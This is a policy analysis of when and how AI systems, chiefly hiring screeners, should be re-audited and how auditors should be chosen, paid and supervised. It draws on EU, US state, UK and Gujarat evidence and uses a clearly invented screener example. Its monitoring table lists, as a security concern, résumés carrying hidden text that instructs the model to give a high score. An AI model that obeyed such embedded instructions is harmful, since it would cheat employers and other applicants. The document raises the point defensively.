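According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model also becomes a provider of the model itself only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the company only has to document its changes and the new training data. If it can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

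Fine-tuning a hiring tool would fall far below these limits. Suppose the warehouse company fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 5,000 past applications of 2,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times, for a total of 30 million tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, that takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the lower limit.

The test also applies only to downstream companies, not to the model's original developer (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The European Commission's guidelines (2025) treat everything the developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must keep its documentation up to date, but an update doesn't trigger a new check of the products built on the model.

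Computing power would be a poor trigger for a new audit, because fine-tuning that uses little of it can greatly change a model's behaviour. The Commission designed its computing-power test to decide who must document a general-purpose model, not when to repeat an audit.

### Change plans for medical devices

Normally, the developer of a medical device that the FDA cleared through a 510(k) notification must file a new notification if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed developers to include a "predetermined change control plan" in an application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

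The FDA asks that a plan describe the changes, give a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan for a hypothetical sepsis alert might allow yearly retraining on newer hospital records, but let the developer release a new version only if it still catches at least 60 percent of cases overall and 55 percent in each large patient group.

This is a better model for hiring and lending than the EU's self-assessed plans, because an outsider can reject a vague description or a weak test. But the developer still runs the tests on each update, so someone else should occasionally repeat them. A plan is also hard to write for a product built on a rented model, because the developer can't describe a version that its supplier hasn't made yet. It can only specify the tests that any replacement must pass. The model also requires a reviewer with the expertise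 to judge plans, and no agency currently provides one for hiring tools.

### Colorado's notice of updates

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 requires developers to tell deployers about material updates, but it doesn't require deployers to test anything in response, so the notice doesn't trigger a re-audit. Other triggers still depend on such notices, because the warehouse company can't check a change it doesn't know about.

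CERRE finds that the AI Act has few rules on how companies should notify one another of changes. The Act does require a high-risk system's provider and the suppliers of its parts, including models, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A vendor could use this agreement to get advance notice of model updates, which Colorado's law may not guarantee. An audit law should require suppliers to give notice before an update takes effect, include the new version number and their test results, and allow customers enough time to run their own tests.

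### What monitoring can detect

A trigger based on results requires monitoring after deployment. For the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sorted the subject into six categories, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, is mainly about generative AI, but its categories also suit a hiring tool:

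| Category | What the invented screener's operators could track |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Pass rates by group, and scores on a stored set of applications |
| Operations | Outages, and résumés that the parser failed to read |
| Human factors | How often recruiters overrule the score |
| Security | Hidden text in résumés that instructs the model to give a high score |
| Compliance | Whether applicants received the notices that the law requires |
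| Large-scale impacts | Whether many employers reject the same people |

A re-audit rule would need several methods that are missing. Participants in the workshops wanted ways to set a baseline and to decide how far a system may depart from it before someone must act. They had trouble detecting gradual drift, combining logs from different parts of a system, and finding reliable correct answers to compare outputs against. Some asked whether to retest on a schedule or after particular events, and how monitoring differs from an audit. Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' opinions, so their report can't show how often monitoring fails. But a law that required a new audit after "significant drift" would refer to a standard that doesn't exist yet, so the law or its regulations would have to specify how to measure drift and how much of it requires a new audit.

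Statistical noise also limits what monitoring can do. Suppose an employer receives applications from 500 men and 500 women a month, and the screener passes 30 percent of each. A change then cuts the women's rate to 24 percent, an impact ratio of 0.8. If the employer tests each month's gap at the usual 5 percent level, it has a slightly better than even chance of detecting the change in the first month. With 100 applicants of each sex, the chance is about one in six. Over a year with no change, monthly tests would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

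The vendor can avoid much of this delay with a replay test, which scores the same 10,000 stored applications with the old and new versions before any real applicant encounters the new one. Besides comparing pass rates, the vendor should count the individual decisions that change, since two versions can have the same impact ratio and reject different people. The test can't show how recruiters will react to the new scores or how the screener will treat a new kind of applicant, so the employer still needs to monitor real results.

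### One screener through a year of changes

In this invented case, the vendor first sells the screener in January 2028, and an outside auditor examines it that month. Women pass at 94 percent of the men's rate. In February, the vendor rewrites the system prompt to give more weight to recent experience. In April, the AI company updates the language model. In June, the warehouse company uses the vendor's fine-tuning service to train the model on its own past hiring decisions. In September, the warehouse company lowers the cut-off from 70 to 60.

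The table shows whether each rule would require a new check if it applied to this screener and nobody had audited the screener since January. The impact ratios come from replaying the same stored applications each time.

| Rule | February: new prompt | April: model update | June: fine-tuning | September: lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio after the change | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
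| Yearly clock, as in New York City | No | No | No | No |
| Invented list covering prompts, models, training and cut-offs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented limit: more than 0.05 below the previous version | No | No | Yes | No |
| Invented limit: more than 0.05 below the audited version | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU substantial modification (self-assessment) | Only if unplanned and it affects compliance | Probably, unless planned | Probably, unless planned; the warehouse company could become the provider | Probably not, if the vendor assessed that range |
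| EU compute test (model documentation only) | No | No | No | No |
| FDA change plan (different sector: medical devices) | No, if the plan covers it and it passes the tests | Probably, because the plan could hardly describe it | No, if the plan covers local retraining and it passes the tests | No, if the FDA authorised that range |
| Colorado (notice only, no check) | Vendor gives notice if the change is material | Vendor gives notice if the change is material and it knows of it | No notice, because the employer made the change | No notice, because the employer made the change |

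None of the real rules that cover hiring would require an outside audit at any of the four steps. Under a yearly audit rule, the auditor would return in January 2029, seven months after the ratio fell below 0.8. The EU rule might require two or three new assessments, but the vendor or the warehouse company would carry them out. An incident rule would take effect only if somebody noticed the harm.

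The September change shows that a list alone is too crude. Lowering the cut-off raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.86, yet the list would require the same full audit for it as for the fine-tuning that did the most damage. The lower cut-off still deserves some attention, because recruiters now have more applications to read and may skim them.

### Matching the check to the change

A tiered rule can combine these triggers so that each covers gaps in the others. Every change gets an automatic test, and the larger ones also get an outside audit:

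| Change or event | Check | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Any change, including a prompt edit or a new cut-off | Automatic replay and paired tests, with the results saved in a log | Before the change takes effect |
| A new or updated model, fine-tuning, or use for a new kind of job or applicant | Outside audit of the affected parts | Before the change takes effect |
| A test result beyond the limit, or a credible report of serious harm | Return to the last audited version or suspend use, then an outside audit | Immediately |
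| No reported change | Outside audit of the whole system and the log | Every year |

The automatic tests should compare each version with the last one that passed an outside audit. The auditor should approve the measures and limits in advance and keep some test applications secret. Participants in the NIST workshops warned of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim for it. The auditor should also replace old test applications regularly so that the set reflects current applicants.

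A company could still evade the rule by leaving changes out of the log. At the yearly audit, the auditor can compare the log with the files in use and replay old applications through the live system. Any unexplained difference should trigger a full audit. Urgent repairs need an exception so that a vendor can fix a harmful fault the same day and have the auditor examine the repair afterwards.

Suppose the vendor edits the prompt 26 times in a year, replaces the model once and fine-tunes it once. At invented prices of $500 for an automatic test, $20,000 for a partial audit and $50,000 for a full audit, 28 tests, two partial audits and one yearly full audit would cost $104,000. Full audits of all 28 changes would cost $1.4 million. A small employer could rely on the vendor's tests of the shared parts and pay only to check its own cut-off and outcomes.

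In the invented case, the February prompt would pass the automatic test and go into use the same day. The April update would need an outside audit first, so the vendor's contract would have to require the AI company to keep the old model available until the auditor finished. The automatic test would block the June version before it rejected anyone. In September, the warehouse company could use saved scores to calculate the effect of the lower cut-off. In January, the auditor could check whether recruiters had read the extra applications.

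## Choosing, paying and supervising auditors

The company under audit usually picks and pays the auditor. Suppose the warehouse company pays an auditor $50,000 a year and would normally keep that auditor for five years. If the auditor reports in the first year that the screener fails, it may lose the remaining $200,000 to a more lenient competitor. That risk can influence the report even if nobody offers a bribe.

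Credit rating agencies face the same conflict when companies pay for their own ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

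*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, classes an auditor under contract to the audited company as second-party, not third-party. Under ISO's definition, the same auditor could be third-party. A law that asks only for a "third-party" or "independent" audit therefore leaves open who chooses and pays the auditor, and drafters should specify both.

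### A randomised experiment in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, introduced yearly outside audits for highly polluting industrial plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

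Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 plants, about half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
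- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of readings.

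Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the new system than at one in the old system. This is strong evidence that the incentives changed auditors' behaviour, and that the experiment didn't simply attract more honest firms.

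The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, puts the drop at 28 percent. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this effect, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

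The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but no randomly chosen group in the new system went without it for comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for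 leniency, even with some repeat visits.

In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee.

### What carries over to AI audits

Repeat checks should work even better for some AI audits than for pollution audits. Emissions can change between two visits, but a second auditor who recounts the same job applications should get exactly the same impact ratio. The threat of a recount can also deter auditors from falsifying many reports. If a regulator rechecks a random fifth of audits and rechecks always expose false reports, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89 percent chance of being caught.

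Judgements are harder to recheck than counts. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a bank searched hard enough for a less discriminatory scorecard, so an accuracy bonus might reward the first auditor for guessing the second's opinion. Bonuses should depend only on the parts of an audit that have a verifiable answer.

Random assignment also requires enough auditors who can do the same work. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the Gujarat plants, most of which made textiles. In New York, three firms produced more than half of the published hiring audits. An auditor who can check a résumé screener may know nothing about sepsis, so a regulator would need a separate list of qualified auditors for each field, and would have to exclude any with ties to the company being audited. If a list had only three auditors, each would soon be assigned to the same companies again, though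 the companies still couldn't dismiss an auditor for a bad report.

The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over. Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off, and it often penalised plants when it had evidence of violations. New York City allows any impact ratio, so more honest audits there would put much less pressure on employers.

Random assignment probably wouldn't persuade more employers to publish audits, either. About 70 percent of plants in the new system filed an audit in each year. In the old system, 74 percent filed in the first year and 64 percent in the second, and neither year's difference between the systems was statistically significant. Plants that filed nothing usually claimed that the rule didn't apply to them, as many New York employers do.

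### Comparing the remedies

Each common remedy for the conflict of interest deals with a different part of it:

| Remedy | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation, an official check of an auditor's competence and practices | Incompetent audits | A competent auditor may still want to please the client |
| Random assignment | Companies shopping for a lenient auditor | Needs several qualified auditors in each field |
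| Pooled funding | Clients withholding payment after a bad report | Does little if the client still chooses the auditor |
| Rotation | Overly close relationships, and mistakes that the same auditor repeats | The client chooses the next auditor too |
| Ban on consulting for audited clients | Auditors judging their own advice, or going easy on a client to win other work | Auditors still want to be rehired for the next audit |
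| Liability for bad audits | False or careless reports that somebody discovers | Rejected applicants rarely see the report |
| Legal protection for uninvited researchers | Companies using legal threats to stop outside tests | Gives no access to prompts or hiring records |

Certification and rotation can fail even when used together, as they did in Gujarat's old system. Auditors there had the required qualifications and had to give up a plant after three years, but their income still depended on plants choosing them.

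American financial auditing relies mainly on supervision and limits on consulting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The law also restricts what else auditors can sell their clients. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported mandatory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. The American remedy is weaker than the one tested in Gujarat because companies still choose and pay their auditors.

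The AI proposal closest to the Gujarat system is in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and help pay for their work through industry fees. The proposal is aimed mainly at developers of AI models, but a state could use the same arrangement for employers. Its weakness is that the fee scheme would be opt-in, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. A law that requires audits can also require companies to pay the fees.

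Auditors may also hope for jobs or future access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has rules on independence. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules overlook recent employment, past consulting, pending job offers and donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Longer disclosure forms and waiting periods could close these gaps.

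Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address. An evaluator with no financial ties to a company may still soften a report in the hope of being invited back. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, chose the outside assessors who work inside their companies. Disclosure can't remove this pressure, but a legal right of access could, because the company could no longer keep a critical auditor from returning.

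Another option is to give a company's critics a say in choosing the auditor. Upstart paid for the investigation of its lending model, but two advocacy organisations were parties to the agreement that appointed the monitor. This approach suits a dispute with identifiable critics better than thousands of routine audits.

Uninvited researchers avoid the conflict of interest because the company neither chooses nor pays them. ProPublica exposed COMPAS's unequal error rates without a contract with the tool's developer. But a researcher who sends invented résumés to a real résumé-screening system may violate the website's terms and risk a lawsuit. At an event described by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, one speaker said that real examples of deterred research would help the case for legal protection. Another said that HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, had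 reduced participants' legal risks. But a company can exclude embarrassing topics from a voluntary programme, while a statute could protect any good-faith test that follows basic rules on privacy and safety.

### What California's two laws do

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, both administered by California's Government Operations Agency. The final texts appear in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

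| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A state designation for "independent verification organizations" | A public registry of AI auditors |
| Deadline | Criteria and application rules by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |
| Who must take part | Nobody | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 |
| Entry requirements | The agency sets them after considering expertise, staff and independence | Business details, a description of methods and an annual fee, but no exam or minimum experience |
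| Payment by the audited company | Allowed at market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Allowed if reasonable |
| Main sanction | Loss of the designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general or another authority |

A "covered AI audit" examines the internal measures a company has put in place for an AI system and that are "necessary for compliance with state law". If the warehouse company hires in California and pays an outsider to check that its notices to applicants meet the state's privacy rules, that would be a covered audit, but an audit done only to satisfy New York City's law would not.

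A test of the screener's impact ratio is harder to classify. California forbids discriminatory hiring software but doesn't require employers to test for discrimination, so lawyers could disagree about whether the testing is "necessary" for compliance.

An earlier version of AB 1405, as summarised by the California State Assembly, covered only audits that another state statute required. The final version also covers voluntary audits. Its ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person", and the definition of a covered audit doesn't say who has to commission it. Read literally, the ban might require an employer's own compliance staff, or a researcher whom nobody hired, to register. The legislature probably didn't intend this, since it defined an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party. The agency can adopt regulations and should use them to clarify who must register.

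Neither law requires any company to be audited. SB 813 explicitly rules out such a duty, and AB 1405 regulates only auditors. An employer that never hires an auditor breaks neither law, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". Both laws will matter more if California later requires audits of particular uses of AI.

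### How independent California's auditors will be

AB 1405 prohibits some obvious conflicts of interest. Auditors may not examine a system they helped design or operate, or take an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. A firm may not assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the client in the previous 12 months.

The rule on auditors' future jobs became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred an auditor from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or discussing such a job only while they are working on the audit. Someone could therefore sign a favourable report and start negotiating a job with the same company as soon as the audit ends.

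Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy AB 1405's independence rules. This avoids duplicate rules for a profession that already has a regulator, but it doesn't ensure that an accountant can evaluate a language model.

The law's requirements for what a report must contain are stronger. Auditors have to describe what they didn't assess and any important gaps in their access, suggest ways to fix faults where appropriate, and keep their evidence for ten years. But the report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it or send it to the state. The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, and the law protects an auditor's employees who report violations. The law doesn't require routine rechecks of the kind that exposed false reports in Gujarat.

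Under both laws, the company chooses and pays its auditor. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct financial pressure, but an auditor paid a flat fee may still want to please the company in order to be rehired next year.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that running the registry under an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors shared $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000, which might drive out small firms and university groups. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and the state could charge less and cover the rest from its general budget.

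### The argument over the California laws

Omidyar Network, a philanthropic and investment organisation, told AB 1405's author that the two bills would create a durable framework for AI safety and accountability (Omidyar Network, 2026). OpenAI also supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Some supporters have a commercial interest. For example, the audit firm BABL AI backed an early version of the registry, according to Werner's *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (2025), published on the firm's website.

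The best argument for regulating auditors before requiring audits is that a shortage of qualified auditors can otherwise become a reason not to require audits, as it has in the European Union. If California gets its auditor criteria and registry working, a later audit law could take effect sooner.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, Workday and OpenAI, wants the opposite order. In its letter opposing SB 813, it argued that legislators should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification. It warned that the state might otherwise favour particular methods before the field has matured, or adopt criteria that differ from international standards.

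The alliance also objected that SB 813 sets few minimum qualifications. Applicants don't need auditing experience, a recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. This is a serious weakness, because customers and courts may treat the state's designation as a sign of quality. The agency could fix much of it by including such requirements in its criteria.

SB 813's most contested provision concerns lawsuits over harm caused by AI systems. It makes an audit performed under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The alliance argued that this could pressure companies into buying supposedly voluntary audits, and that the bill didn't specify how a standard becomes "identified". It wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish fault. The final text provides only that failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability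 under the law.

That pressure may be useful, since few companies would otherwise have a reason to hire an auditor. But the standards need to be demanding, or companies will buy the easiest audit that might impress a judge. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if its product was certified at the time it injured someone or damaged property. Developers would then have had an even stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier.

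The alliance prefers impact assessments and risk management programmes run by the companies themselves, which would leave each company judging its own product.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Neither of California's laws specifies which uses or harms an auditor must examine, so avoiding the first two problems depends on later decisions. Dropping the presumption of reasonable care reduced the risk that the laws would protect companies more than the public.

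### Britain's plan to build a profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to improve audit quality: certifying or registering individual auditors, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chooses to work towards the first and judges the market too immature for the other two. It argues that certifying a method now could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make the method harder to update.

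The government planned to bring together a group of professional and standards bodies. In its first year, the group would write a voluntary code of ethics and help define the skills auditors need. It would also identify the information auditors need from clients, because companies unsure what is required may fear sharing too much. Certification or registration would come later. A separate £11 million fund would support new methods of assessing highly capable AI systems.

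California will require auditors to register by a fixed date, though it has not yet settled what a competent auditor must know. Britain is trying to settle that first and has set no date for making anything compulsory. Britain's approach is better for finding out what good auditors do, but California's gives a regulator at least some power over bad ones. Neither approach changes who chooses and pays the auditor, so training or registering auditors would not remove the temptation to please whoever hires them.

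For *Going pro?*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts in the field, who broadly agreed that auditors need technical and legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs and who should certify it. Some also worried that technical standards would narrow what auditors examine. The paper recommends separate certification tracks for different specialisms. These would also help a regulator draw up the field-specific lists that random assignment needs.

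### How many auditors there are and what they charge

Nobody has a reliable count of AI auditors. The British roadmap counts 524 companies with about 12,500 employees in the country's AI assurance market, but it also cites an earlier estimate of 161 firms, so the total may depend heavily on the definition. "Assurance" includes much more than auditing, and the roadmap says third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. These firms also report trouble finding people with the full range of skills.

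A modest audit law would need hundreds of auditors. Suppose a state required 2,000 employers to be audited every year and adopted Gujarat's limit of 15 audits per team. It would need 134 teams, or 536 people if each team had four members, as in Gujarat. Finding that many people with the right mix of skills would be difficult, particularly if hospitals and lenders needed audits too.

Reliable public figures for the price of an AI audit are even harder to find. An unusually low price can be a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat, so regulators could require auditors to report their fees and hours in confidence, then recheck the cheapest audits more often. California doesn't collect either figure for its registry.

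A fixed-fee system would also need different fees for different kinds of audit. An auditor given clean records could probably calculate New York's required ratios in a few days, whereas testing the prompt, reading the logs and interviewing recruiters might take weeks. The regulator could pay several teams to run pilot audits of each kind and base the fees on the hours they needed. Fees too low to cover those hours would give auditors a reason to skip some tests.

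## Making audit findings change a system

An auditor who finds that the warehouse company's screener passes too few women can report the failure and refuse to give a clean opinion, but can't rewrite the prompt, lower the cut-off or make the company stop using the product. Whoever drafts an audit law has to decide who will have the power to do those things.

| What can follow a bad result | For the invented screener | Who needs the power |
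|---|---|---|
| Private correction | The vendor rewrites the prompt, or the employer moves the cut-off | The company itself; a contract can let the employer demand a repair from the vendor |
| Publication | The impact ratio appears under the names of the employer and the product | A regulator, or a statute that overrides confidentiality clauses |
| Deadline to repair | The ratio must reach 0.8 within 60 days, and an auditor tests it again | A regulator that can issue binding orders |
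| Suspension | Recruiters read every application until the repair passes | The employer can do this voluntarily; a regulator or court has to be able to force it |
| Fine | The employer or vendor pays for the violation | A regulator or court, within limits set by statute |
| Evidence in court | A rejected applicant uses the report in a discrimination case | A court that can compel disclosure and award damages |

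Private correction is the quickest of these, but outsiders may never learn whether it happened. Correction under a deadline can take months. The European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu in May 2026 under the EU's Digital Services Act and gave it until 28 August to submit a plan to fix its faults. According to Brussels Signal's *Temu fined €200 million over sale of illegal goods* (2026), a board of regulators then had a month to review the plan, and the Commission had another month to set a timetable. The timetable could therefore arrive five months after the fine. Suppose 1,000 women a month apply through a screener that passes 12 percent of women and 20 percent of men. Over five months, 400 fewer women pass than would at the men's rate.

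A regulator can prevent that harm by suspending the screener during the repair, because recruiters can read applications without it. Suspending a sepsis alert is riskier, since nurses may have come to depend on it. Regulators should therefore consider what will replace a system during the repair before they suspend it.

### Publishing a result without a pass mark

New York City lets an employer publish an impact ratio of 0.33 and keep using the hiring tool, and the State Comptroller found that the city barely enforced even the duty to publish. Because the city sets no minimum ratio, any pressure to improve the tool has to come from people who read the published results. Applicants are poorly placed to apply that pressure, since someone who needs a warehouse job can't choose to be scored by a different screener.

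Publishing audit findings should work better when the audit compares named products that customers can switch between, such as the screening tools employers choose from. The best-known evidence comes from a case of this kind.

### Face analysis after a public audit

In a 2018 study called Gender Shades, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classifies the gender of a face. They named three suppliers: IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, which makes Face++. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same set of photographs in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. The differences were largest for darker-skinned women:

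| Product | Error rate in the first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates across all faces fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon's overall rate was 8.7 percent and Kairos's was 6.6 percent.

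Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos the first time, so the last two rows can't serve as a control group. Those two companies may have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name, and a company might have been planning an update anyway. An effect of the audit is still plausible because all three named companies improved quickly, and most of all on the group for which the audit had found the worst errors.

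The improvement may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which both had been publicly audited. Companies may fix the faults an auditor publishes but not related ones, which is a reason to vary the tests from year to year.

Publicity can also lead a company to withdraw a system. Verma and colleagues describe how Twitter acknowledged a problem with the software that cropped photographs for previews, and stopped using it for most photographs. Twitter could easily show the whole photograph instead, but an employer with 10,000 applications has no equally easy substitute for its screener.

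### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act is a much larger test of mandatory audits. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits examine systems in use, including the algorithms that recommend posts, the handling of complaints and the protection of children, though they don't concern jobs or loans. Each company hires its own auditor every year. If the auditor's opinion is anything other than positive, the company must act on the recommendations or publish its reasons for not doing so.

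Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The overall opinions were mostly negative in both of the first two rounds, as KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the count | 19 | 23 |
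| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Negative share of conclusions on individual duties | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives 18 negative reports for 2024, probably because it includes the two services without an overall opinion. A service can fail overall while meeting nearly all of its duties, so the last row is a better measure of how well companies comply.

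Some of the fall from 11 to 6 percent is probably progress. Negative conclusions about manipulative design fell from about 26 to 5 percent, and those about recommendation systems disappeared. Several platforms stopped showing any advertisements to minors. But negative conclusions rose from 15 to 43 percent on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content. KPMG, which sells these audits, also found little evidence on whether companies' corrections to their reporting systems last.

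Those percentages exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so an auditor who declines to judge a doubtful area can make the results look better. Four of the services in the 2025 count were also new. Even a real improvement could have come from the Commission's investigations or its new guidelines instead of the audits.

### What X did with a critical audit

X, the social network, shows how a company can escape an unwelcome finding. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in 2024 to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the duties differently. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on matters under investigation.

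When X switched to BDO, it could predict that its new auditor would withhold many conclusions, because BDO belongs to an industry group that had advised its members to do so while the Commission was investigating. Changing auditors is legal and can be healthy, and some rules require it. A regulator could keep companies from using a change to avoid findings by choosing the replacement itself, or by requiring the new auditor to follow up every unresolved finding.

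Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor, and FTI rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), the company again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push users to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected that argument, but only a regulator can order the change.

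### What critics say about the audits

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first reports and found many of them unambitious. In its audit of Facebook, EY skipped 14 provisions that the Commission was investigating, on the grounds that the Commission might hold important evidence EY had not seen. That would justify adding a warning to a conclusion, but hardly omitting the conclusion, because an auditor can still judge the evidence it has. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip provisions for this reason.

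The criteria were weak too. EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, excluded opinions on how to interpret the law, so the audit relied on the statute's wording and any definitions Meta had supplied. For instance, Facebook defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year. An auditor who accepts such definitions is checking whether the company follows its own rules.

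Auditors also did little testing of their own. The law requires platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on, and EY's report did not mention the problem. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the rules for labelling influencers' advertisements. All eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the rule differently and some checked it more rigorously than others.

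The regulator can remedy all of these faults by defining the vague terms and prescribing a minimum set of tests before the audit year begins. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025, are a step in that direction. Most companies compared their practices with the guidelines in the 2026 audit round, though reports from that round were still appearing in early December.

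### What the Commission did

The Commission has the powers that New York's law lacks. It can demand information, accept binding promises in place of a fine, order changes, fine a company up to 6 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover, and add daily penalties if the company doesn't comply (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Only a court can impose a ban, and in essence only if the company refuses to remove illegal content.

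By January 2026, KPMG counted 58 requests for information, which had led to 15 investigations. Three had ended, two with binding promises and one with a fine of €120 million for X. The European Commission then fined Temu €200 million in May and AliExpress, another marketplace, €550 million in July, bringing total fines to €870 million. In November, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law (European Commission, 2026).

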